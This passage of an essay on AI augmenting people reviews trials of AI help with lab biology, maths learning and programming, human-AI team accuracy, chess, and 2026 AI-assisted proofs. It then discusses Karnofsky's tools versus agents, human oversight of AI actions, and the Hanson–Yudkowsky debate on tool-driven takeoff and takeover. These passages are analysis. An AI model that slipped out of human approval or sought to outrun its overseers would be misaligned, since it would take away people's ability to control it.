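That interval is so wide that AI might have cut the success rate to a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have been ahead. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a survey of specialists and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is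 therefore much stronger evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one.

Other measures in the trial lean towards AI helping a little:

- 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they got there about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.
- The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.
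- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks put the benefit at 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

A benefit of somewhere between nothing and a doubling seems the most reasonable reading.

### Why the desk and the bench gave different answers

Test scores contrast sharply with practical help. One of the researchers on the bench trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The bench participants had access to o3 from the first day.

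Some of the contrast could be chance, but probably not all of it. The desk trial found about three and a half times as many right answers, while the pooled estimate from the bench trial has an upper limit of 2.62. The odds ratio for growing cells is about 1.8, compared with 4.16 in the desk trial. The two trials didn't measure the same thing, so these comparisons are rough.

The simplest explanation is that the desk problems mostly required knowledge of facts and procedures, while the laboratory work also required manual skill and visual judgment. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. It's easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from a paragraph.

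Getting useful answers also takes judgement. An expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed that something went wrong, worked out which details matter and put them in the right technical terms. A novice at the bench has to do all of that before they can ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to spot a wrong answer or to think of a useful follow-up question. The heaviest AI users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between week 2 and week 8, people with AI came to rate it as less helpful, while the internet-only group grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

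The results for individual tasks complicate this explanation. Growing cells is reputed to be a craft learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to do it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA seems more like a problem people can solve at a desk, because the hard part is choosing the right fragments and reagents. AI gave little or no apparent help with it, because the models often got the sequences and reagents wrong. The AI group first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. So when people lack facts, a tool helps only if it gets those facts right. People can also acquire more hands-on skill than experts expect when they have unlimited attempts and eight weeks to practise.

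Unaided ability still mattered. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, with an odds ratio of 1.95. In the AI group the odds ratio was 1.84, though its interval just includes no effect. If AI made up for weaker reasoning, the second figure should have been clearly smaller. The numbers are too small to be sure, but they show no sign that it did.

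Participants in both trials used models from 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and those in the laboratory trial got GPT-5 partway through. Companies have released far more capable models since. A model that reliably chose the right DNA fragments would have removed one of the main obstacles in the laboratory, and people have had more practice at getting useful answers from AI. The laboratory result is therefore a poor estimate of how much today's models would help a novice, and probably too low. The need for steady hands and a trained eye should change more slowly, unless robots take over that work or people get live guidance through a camera.

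### Remembering where to look

These trials measured people while they had the tool. What people can do afterwards without it is a separate question, which psychologists were studying well before chatbots existed.

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Google Effects on Memory*. In one, people typed trivia into a computer, and those who believed it would erase the trivia remembered more than those who believed it would save it. In another, people were better at remembering which folder a statement was saved in than at remembering the statement. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that we treat computers rather like well-informed friends, remembering where to find a fact instead of the fact itself.

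Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Another of the experiments had found that people took longer to name the print colour of computer-related words after hard trivia questions, which suggested that the questions made them think of computers. Camerer and colleagues couldn't reproduce that finding in 2018, when they repeated 21 social-science experiments from leading journals. The experiment on saving has held up better, though Schooler and Storm found in 2021 that people remembered saved information less well only when they had reason to trust the saving process. This fits Clark and Chalmers's emphasis on reliability in the case of Otto.

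Forgetting trivia is a small loss. Someone who no longer knows their friends' phone numbers can still think as well as before. It would be more serious if people with a good tool didn't learn to work things out.

### Practising with an AI

The largest experiment on this took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two forms of access to GPT-4 with nearly a thousand pupils during maths practice. One group used a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used a hint tutor, whose instructions included the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a rule to give hints rather than answers. A third group practised with only their textbooks and notes.

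Each 90-minute session had the same plan. A teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam with their books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the marks, from which it's possible to work out the average for each group out of 100:

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
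|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. That drop was 5.4 marks, with a margin of error of about 4, so the true loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 marks. The hint tutor raised practice marks by 127%, but exam marks were about the same as with textbooks, so even the better tool produced no measurable extra learning.

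Bastani and colleagues think the plain chatbot did harm mainly because pupils asked it for answers and skipped the thinking. The most common message from pupils was "What is the answer?" Pupils might also have learned the chatbot's mistakes, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. If so, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for faulty reasoning, which was by far the chatbot's most common kind of error.

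Pupils with the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the hint tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam when they hadn't. The weakest pupils gained most from AI during practice, which narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils, but that narrowing had disappeared by the exam.

Adults who already have a profession show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to do two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and half could also use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Both groups then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI, and the group that had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4%.

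The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. But all 26 of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, though Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison. A plausible reason is that the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

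Both speed and quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who only had it write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. Four who kept asking it to debug their code were slowest and scored lowest, taking 31 minutes and averaging 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious and might have done better with any tool. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so extra time alone doesn't seem to help.

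These programmers also had little reason to learn. They received a flat fee, had instructions to finish as quickly as possible, and would probably never use Trio again. An engineer who has to maintain the code next month may well take more care. Unlike the Turkish pupils, some of the programmers realised what had happened, and several said afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had looked at the details more closely.

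*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a later experiment that gives similar evidence. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The cause is unclear because the help may have held them back, or people who were struggling may have asked for more of it.

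*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A certain pattern in practice records was associated with slower growth in skill for most users, but not for those on the rosters of two elite programming contests. The paper interprets this to mean that contests which ban AI select people who use it alongside practice and screen out those who use it instead of practicing. That's plausible, but a study of records can't easily separate good habits from talent.

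There is also evidence that people can learn from AI help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to get maths hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without hints, though the two kinds of hint didn't differ significantly from each other. The learners got written hints rather than a chatbot that would do the problem for them, which is probably why the result differs from the plain chatbot's. ChatGPT in early 2024 was much weaker than its successors, so a lack of ability in the model doesn't explain why people sometimes fail to learn from AI.

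### What the person keeps

In these experiments, people often did better with the tool, but their own skills improved no more than they would have without it, and sometimes less. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues, who called AI an "exoskeleton" because consultants with no technical background could do data science with it but lost the ability when they lost access. In Engelbart's terms, the whole system became more capable while the human's training lagged behind.

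The Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot learned less in a 90-minute session than pupils who had worked through the problems themselves, but they didn't forget any maths, so it would be wrong to call this a loss of intelligence. These experiments also don't test whether experts lose a skill by relying on AI for years, because an exam in the same sitting as the practice can't measure slow decay. There is some reason to worry about such decay, as the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they can still fly when it fails.

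Nobody knows how large the effect is outside experiments, either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can watch millions of people use AI but can't see whether they are learning, and that the controlled studies that measure learning are small. It doesn't conclude that AI is eroding skills on a large scale, and the current evidence wouldn't support that conclusion.

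A missing skill matters more when people are likely to need it. Few adults mind being slow at long division, because a calculator is nearly always available and nearly always right. The chatbot in the Turkish school was always available during practice but right only about half the time, so pupils who relied on it had to be able to tell good solutions from bad ones. People learn to do that largely by solving problems and making mistakes, and the chatbot let pupils skip both. The programmers' weakness at finding errors is worrying for the same reason, since an AI that supplies facts and procedure can leave its users with less of the judgement they need to check it.

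Poor judgement also lowers a person's success rate while they still have the tool. Suppose two apprentice mechanics use the same AI, which gives each of them a 95% chance of having the right facts and a 95% chance of having the right procedure, and each has a 90% chance of doing the physical work properly. One spent the first year working faults out before asking the AI and now judges well 80% of the time. The other always asked first and judges well 50% of the time. By the earlier formula, the first apprentice fixes 65% of vans and the second 41%. The second may well have fixed more vans during that first year, in which case an employer who counted only completed repairs would have thought the AI was helping the second apprentice more. The gap would be smaller if the AI could also supply good judgement, since *j* would then depend much less on the apprentice.

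## When the tool is itself an AI, what does the human still add?

A garage whose AI supplies good judgement as well as facts and procedure may not need the apprentice. If the same happens in most kinds of work, augmentation by AI is only a stage on the way to autonomous AI, not the lasting alternative some people hoped for.

### When a team beats both its members

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. It is much easier for the team to outperform the person working alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls that "human augmentation" and reserves "synergy" for teams that outperform each member working alone.

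Suppose an AI diagnoses 100 vans and gets 90 right. A mechanic who would get 75 right alone reviews every diagnosis, corrects 4 of the AI's 10 errors, and overrides 6 of its correct answers. Together they get 90 + 4 − 6 = 88 right, which is 13 more than the mechanic would get alone but 2 fewer than the AI gets without the review.

To improve on the AI, the mechanic has to be right in some cases where the AI is wrong, and to know which cases those are. If the mechanic's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the mechanic would be right about 7 or 8 of the 10 vans that the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to believe could then score 97 or 98. If the mechanic also gets those 10 vans wrong, choosing between their answers can't improve on the AI's score. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) has a term for each requirement, one for how strongly the two members'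 errors are correlated and one for how well confidence tracks being right.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the human corrects, and *o* the share of its correct answers that the human spoils. The team's accuracy is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ao*. The mechanic above has *c* = 4/10 and *o* = 6/90. Here is what the same mechanic does to a worse AI and a better one:

| AI alone | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Team |
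|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 4 | 72 |
| 90 | 4 | 6 | 88 |
| 99 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 92.8 |

This mechanic improves overall accuracy until the AI is about 86% accurate, and reduces it by a growing amount after that, even though the mechanic's own skill hasn't changed. In practice, *c* and *o* wouldn't stay fixed. People presumably override a machine less once they've seen it do well, but the errors that a very good machine still makes are probably harder to spot. If the AI is 99% accurate, a mechanic who catches 40% of its errors can spoil only about one correct answer in 250 without lowering overall accuracy.

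The formula describes a person who accepts or overrides finished answers, but people can also work with an AI in other ways. For example, a mechanic can tell it about a rattle that no sensor picks up. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team exchanging information may settle on an answer that neither member had proposed.

### What happens in experiments

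Most experiments on AI assistance, including the trials with novice biologists, mainly test whether people do better with AI than without it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had also tested the AI alone. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the human or the AI alone, whichever did better.

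The result depended on whether the human or the AI was stronger alone, which is consistent with the table. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams beat their better member by 0.46 when that was the human and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case from this analysis in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

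Teams did worse at making decisions, such as sorting items into categories, and better at creating things, such as text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. That left some hope that people were learning to work with AI, or that newer AI was easier to work with.

Later data don't support that hope. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, teams fell short of the better of the two, human or AI, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave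 explanations.

There are reasons not to read too much into the 0.35. Fewer than one result in ten had the necessary comparison, and the experiments varied greatly. Choosing the better of two noisy scores after seeing the results also slightly overstates solo performance, and a manager has to choose beforehand. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which lag well behind the models. Because AI has become stronger since, that delay probably makes the result too favorable to teams, if anything.

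The 2026 analysis was itself done by people working with AI. AI agents searched for papers, screened them, extracted the numbers and combined the results. The three researchers designed the rules and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

People don't always defer to the AI when it is better, partly because nobody tells them when that is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites evidence that people discount AI advice even when it's right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that teams do better when people find out afterwards whether they were right, especially if the AI also explains its answers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends deciding in advance when the human and the AI should judge separately before conferring, and when people should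 accept the AI's answer automatically. If a team followed that advice sensibly and the AI kept improving, the team would accept more of the AI's answers automatically every year.

### Chess

In 1993, when chess programs could already beat almost every human, Vinge suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter some tournaments. He wondered how a human could use a program's power "to get something even better", and hoped that such teams would do for IA research what computer entrants had done for AI.

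In 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue while world champion, Garry Kasparov tried "advanced chess", in which each player had a computer at the board. He had just beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but their match with computers ended 3–3. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

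In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers that they were very good at directing. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a good process could beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process. So at that stage, knowing what to ask the engines and when to doubt them was more valuable than skill at chess itself.

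Chess engines then improved until players had little reason to doubt their moves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest engines of the time. A grandmaster who overrides a top engine today is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over a move, nearly all top games end in draws. A few specialists may still help by choosing which lines to analyse, but this rarely changes the result.

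The useful partnership between humans and computers in chess lasted between ten and twenty years. Licklider's heavily hedged guess of 15 years for human-computer partnership in general would have been fairly accurate for chess.

Other work may not go the way chess did, because chess has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning, and a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. A van's owner might prefer a cheap repair that lasts until next spring, and the mechanic has to find that out by talking to them. But an AI can ask the owner too, so the mechanic has an advantage only while people are better at getting this kind of information.

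### Experienced programmers

Programming is closer to ordinary work. In METR's first trial (abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced developers were given 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading tools in the first half of 2025.

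The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. People who can't tell whether a tool is helping will find it hard to decide when to use it.

People still quote this result, but it describes the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

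METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI and some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. METR calls the new data only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, and tools have improved since.

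Neither trial shows whether developers and AI are complementary, since METR didn't have the AI do the same tasks alone. But there was some sign in the second trial that developers were becoming more like managers, who hand out tasks and check the results. Some developers had one or more agents working while they did something else, and they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken them.

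### The 2026 proofs in mathematics

AI has recently done work in mathematics that the best mathematicians had failed to do for generations. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smoothly moving fluid can "blow up" under these equations, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

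In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company describes how about 10,000 AI agents found a blow-up in 88 hours. Their proof covers the forced case, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's researchers did the following:

1. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that fluids stay smooth and others for a disproof.
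2. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours, by finding a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.
3. They took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

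Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared the researchers to a bumble bee cross-pollinating the groups. This is real guidance, but it looks more like running a laboratory than doing mathematics, and a program could probably do much of it.

Humans had also contributed much before the agents began. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities from an infinite cascade of layers but couldn't keep the force smooth. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from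 the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been more hands-on. They chose Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme and spent most of a year making slow progress on it with several AI models. In August 2026 they obtained a blow-up result for the forced Euler equations. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". Tao (2026) noted that they then spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form.

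In November they proved blow-up for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations, again with heavy use of AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as stronger than OpenAI's result. It's harder to prove because they couldn't choose a helpful force, and it also settles the forced question, since a force of zero is smooth. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the strategy as building an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies close to it. Mathematicians had expected this might work.

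The November proof came ten weeks later, in a period when the models were improving quickly, and nobody has published what a large group of agents would have done with the unforced problem in November. The two results therefore don't establish that humans working closely with AI beat AI working nearly alone. For the simpler Euler equations, OpenAI's agents had already found an unforced blow-up in September, and Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu added a proof in November that people can read.

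On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and thinks current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge does seem to have guided the work, but that doesn't show that the AI needed him, since his guidance may only have saved time. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

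Marcus makes a better point about checking. These proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. In most work, a person who is often wrong does harm by overriding a machine that is usually right, but with Lean, a bad human suggestion wastes time and can't get into the finished proof, so *o* in the formula above falls to zero. A mathematician who is much weaker than the AI can therefore improve the team by having one good idea in a hundred, as long as the other ninety-nine don't take too long to try. Doctors have nothing like Lean, so complementarity in mathematics may not carry over to medicine.

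Lean also takes over proof checking that people used to do. According to Quanta Magazine, people still have to make sure that the statement the computer has checked is the one mathematicians meant. This is a much smaller job than checking the Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines of code.

Less formal research still needs more supervision. Before critically reading a promising argument, the mathematician Najib Idrissi asks two or three other models to find what's wrong with it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he warns that the models' errors aren't independent, so their agreement doesn't settle whether the argument is correct. A human reader is useful here partly because they make different mistakes than the models do.

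### Understanding, and choosing the question

Perhaps humans can still contribute by understanding the result. McBurnett reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao asks what to do with a verified proof that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted the AI. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining results and finding the right proof of them. He also expects AI to get considerably better at explaining.

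The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something counts as a proof only if it gives humans insight. By that definition, mathematics always needs people. But the definition doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Insight matters a great deal to people who want to understand a theorem, though anyone who only needs to know whether it holds, such as an engineer, can use it without that insight.

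Humans may also still add the choice of what to work on. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives the example of Alan Turing, who in 1936 noticed that a clerk mechanically following rules could itself be an object of mathematics, an idea that was on no list of open problems. AI hasn't clearly done anything comparable, but the division between what humans and AI contribute is already less clear. In August, Anthropic described a new result that Claude found unintentionally while working on a request about the Riemann hypothesis, which it couldn't resolve at the time. Claude then drafted a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

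### Tools, agents and competition

People might also want to stay in charge of the work even if they don't improve it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential proposal along these lines in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. He distinguished tools from agents. Google Maps is a tool. It works out the best route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky suggested that even a very powerful AI could work like this, calculating which action would best serve some purpose and reporting it without carrying it out. Such a system would not need goals of its own in the sense that worried MIRI, and people could look at its plans before acting on them.

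The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. He gave two reasons. First, a system that has to wait for a person is slower and more expensive than one that acts, so companies and armies with agents will beat those without. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent, because an AI that can choose which experiments to run, which data to collect and how to use its computing time will learn faster than one that only answers questions.

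Vinge made the competitive argument in 1993, when he wrote that forbidding advances in automation "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The Navier–Stokes project shows how much human approval could slow such work. OpenAI's agents solved the problem in 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages while doing so. If a person had spent ten seconds approving each message, the approvals alone would have taken 7,500 hours, or over ten months without sleep.

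Branwen's prediction has held up well. The leading AI products began as chatbots, which are fairly close to Karnofsky's tools, and within a few years companies were letting them run code and act unattended because customers found that more useful. But a person can stay in control without approving every message, by approving the goal, the budget and the final action, much as a garage owner does without watching every bolt. This takes far less of the person's time, although they see far less of the work.

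A display-only tool doesn't guarantee human control either. Someone who always follows the route on the screen has effectively handed over the driving decisions, and a misleading plan can do harm even if a human carries it out. Karnofsky's distinction protects people only if they sometimes reject the tool's advice for good reasons, which requires the ability to spot errors that was scarce in the team experiments.

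The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks society has more choice than the competitive argument suggests. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that AI that imitates people makes them replaceable and takes away their bargaining power, whereas AI that lets them do new things leaves them with a share of the gains. He thinks technologists, businesses and governments all favour imitation too much. For example, the US taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital, which gives a firm a reason to buy a machine even when a worker with a better tool would be just as productive.

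Changing such incentives could plausibly matter where the two options are close, because it would affect which products companies build and so how good the tools for augmentation become. But it can't make the 88% team as accurate as the 90% machine. A government could still require the mechanic's approval and accept two extra failures in every hundred to keep human control. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the control achieves, and on whether rivals who skip the approval can take the business. The extra failures may be worth accepting if the mechanic's approval protects against a machine that could do something catastrophic, but not if the mechanic is just signing forms.

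On tasks with a clear score, the period when a human and an AI together outperform the AI alone has mostly looked temporary, and it can end quickly. Humans could keep authority over goals and final decisions for much longer, but they would have to keep choosing to do so after the AI had become more competent than they were, sometimes accepting worse results.

Usage data give only a rough idea of how people choose to use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works through it with the model. In Anthropic's own app, automation led by 49% to 47% in August 2025, but augmentation led by 52% to 45% in November, so there was no steady trend in either direction. Among businesses that built Claude into their own software, 77% of use was automation in August 2025. These figures are about a year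 old, and they count conversations rather than the amount of work done. A quick question and an agent's unattended overnight job may each count once, so the shares could stay level even if most of the work moved to AI.

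## Could people improving their tools set off an intelligence explosion?

Good's intelligence explosion needs a designer that can build a better designer. A team of people with their tools might qualify without any change to their brains, because a team that improves its tools gets better at improving tools. But each round of improvement would have to lead to another at least as large, and it's far from obvious that it would.

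### Engelbart's bootstrapping

Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* recommends pursuing the quickest gains first and then using the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones, a strategy he later called bootstrapping. He wanted to start with computer programming, which was sensible because many of the new tools would be programs. Anything that helped the group's programmers would soon give the group better tools.

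Most uses of a tool don't improve the tool itself. Engelbart's opening example is an architect designing a building on a steep hillside with the help of a computer "clerk" and a screen three feet across. The clerk draws the excavation, finds catalogue information, and works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. All this improves the building without changing the clerk. But someone who programs the clerk could use the same equipment to write a better one.

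Engelbart expected any one improvement to trigger a chain of others. He saw no reason why people's intellectual effectiveness couldn't improve as much as travel had since horses and sailing boats. That would be a large gain but not a runaway one. An airliner is perhaps 60 times as fast as a horse over a long distance, and airliners fly no faster now than when Engelbart was writing.

### Hanson's question

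In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the organisation now called MIRI. Hanson had imagined a company called UberTool whose staff would quickly improve a set of tools, using each improved version to make the next, until the company could more or less take over the world.

Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart saw early on that computer tools are unusually good at improving one another, and he understood in some detail what those tools would look like. He led a skilled team for many years, and in 1968 it showed about a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that his team would take over the world, but if tools could produce a takeoff, these looked like ideal conditions.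 Hanson asked what odds would have been reasonable beforehand.

The question is awkward for anyone who expects a single AI project to leave everyone else behind, as Yudkowsky thought one might. They have to explain either why the tool-building project failed despite good odds or, if its odds were poor, why an AI project with much the same plan should do better. The failure alone proves little, since a plan with a one-in-ten chance of success usually fails.

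### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Engelbart*, answered that the plan would have failed because each gain would have contributed too little to the next. Most thinking happens in brain processes that people can't observe and that tools don't touch. For example, people can decide to say the word "apple" but can't tell by introspection how their brain pictures an apple upside down. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had paid too much attention to the symbols people can see and rearrange, and too little to these hidden processes.

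His example is writing. Cutting and pasting is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, and Engelbart might have expected the computer to make a writer 20% more productive. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%, because the computer doesn't help with thinking of good sentences and good arguments. The computer would also do little to speed up the invention of new computer tools if the inventor gets the important ideas away from it, in the shower for example.

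Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with 1950 equipment, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50% gain might not lead to further gains. He gave the example of an optimising compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. Running the compiler on its own code might make it 50% faster, but doing this again would achieve nothing, because the faster compiler makes the same improvements as before, only in less time.

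A tool-building company might do slightly better than the compiler. Yudkowsky imagined a 50% boost leading to a further 10%, and then a further 1%. Those gains wouldn't let the company advance faster than a world with a thousand times as many brains.

The company would also get most of its progress from other people. Engelbart's group depended on outsiders for its computers and electricity, and couldn't make either better or cheaper. If a group makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work adds 0.5% to the total. Yudkowsky argued that nobody would notice 0.5%, when companies and universities routinely put up obstacles that waste more than 10% of their scientists' potential.

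The group also couldn't make up for this by making its staff as capable as Engelbart. Yudkowsky thought no software could do that for an average user, and that it would very probably require rewiring the brain directly. Even large numbers of people with good computers may accomplish little. He gives the example of the Windows Vista shutdown menu, which 43 people worked on for over a year with unimpressive results.

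Yudkowsky picked his percentages without measuring anything, to show how a cascade can die out, and he admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper by Engelbart. Someone who thought that better tools lead to much better ideas could pick numbers that produce a runaway cascade. His argument about hidden brain work is stronger because it gives a reason for the gains to shrink, but it holds only while tools can't do that work.

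### How far a cascade goes

Yudkowsky's three gains multiply to 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67, so the company's productivity rises by about two-thirds and then levels off.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains the general case with *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. For tools, *k* is the feedback factor, the further improvement each unit of improvement causes.

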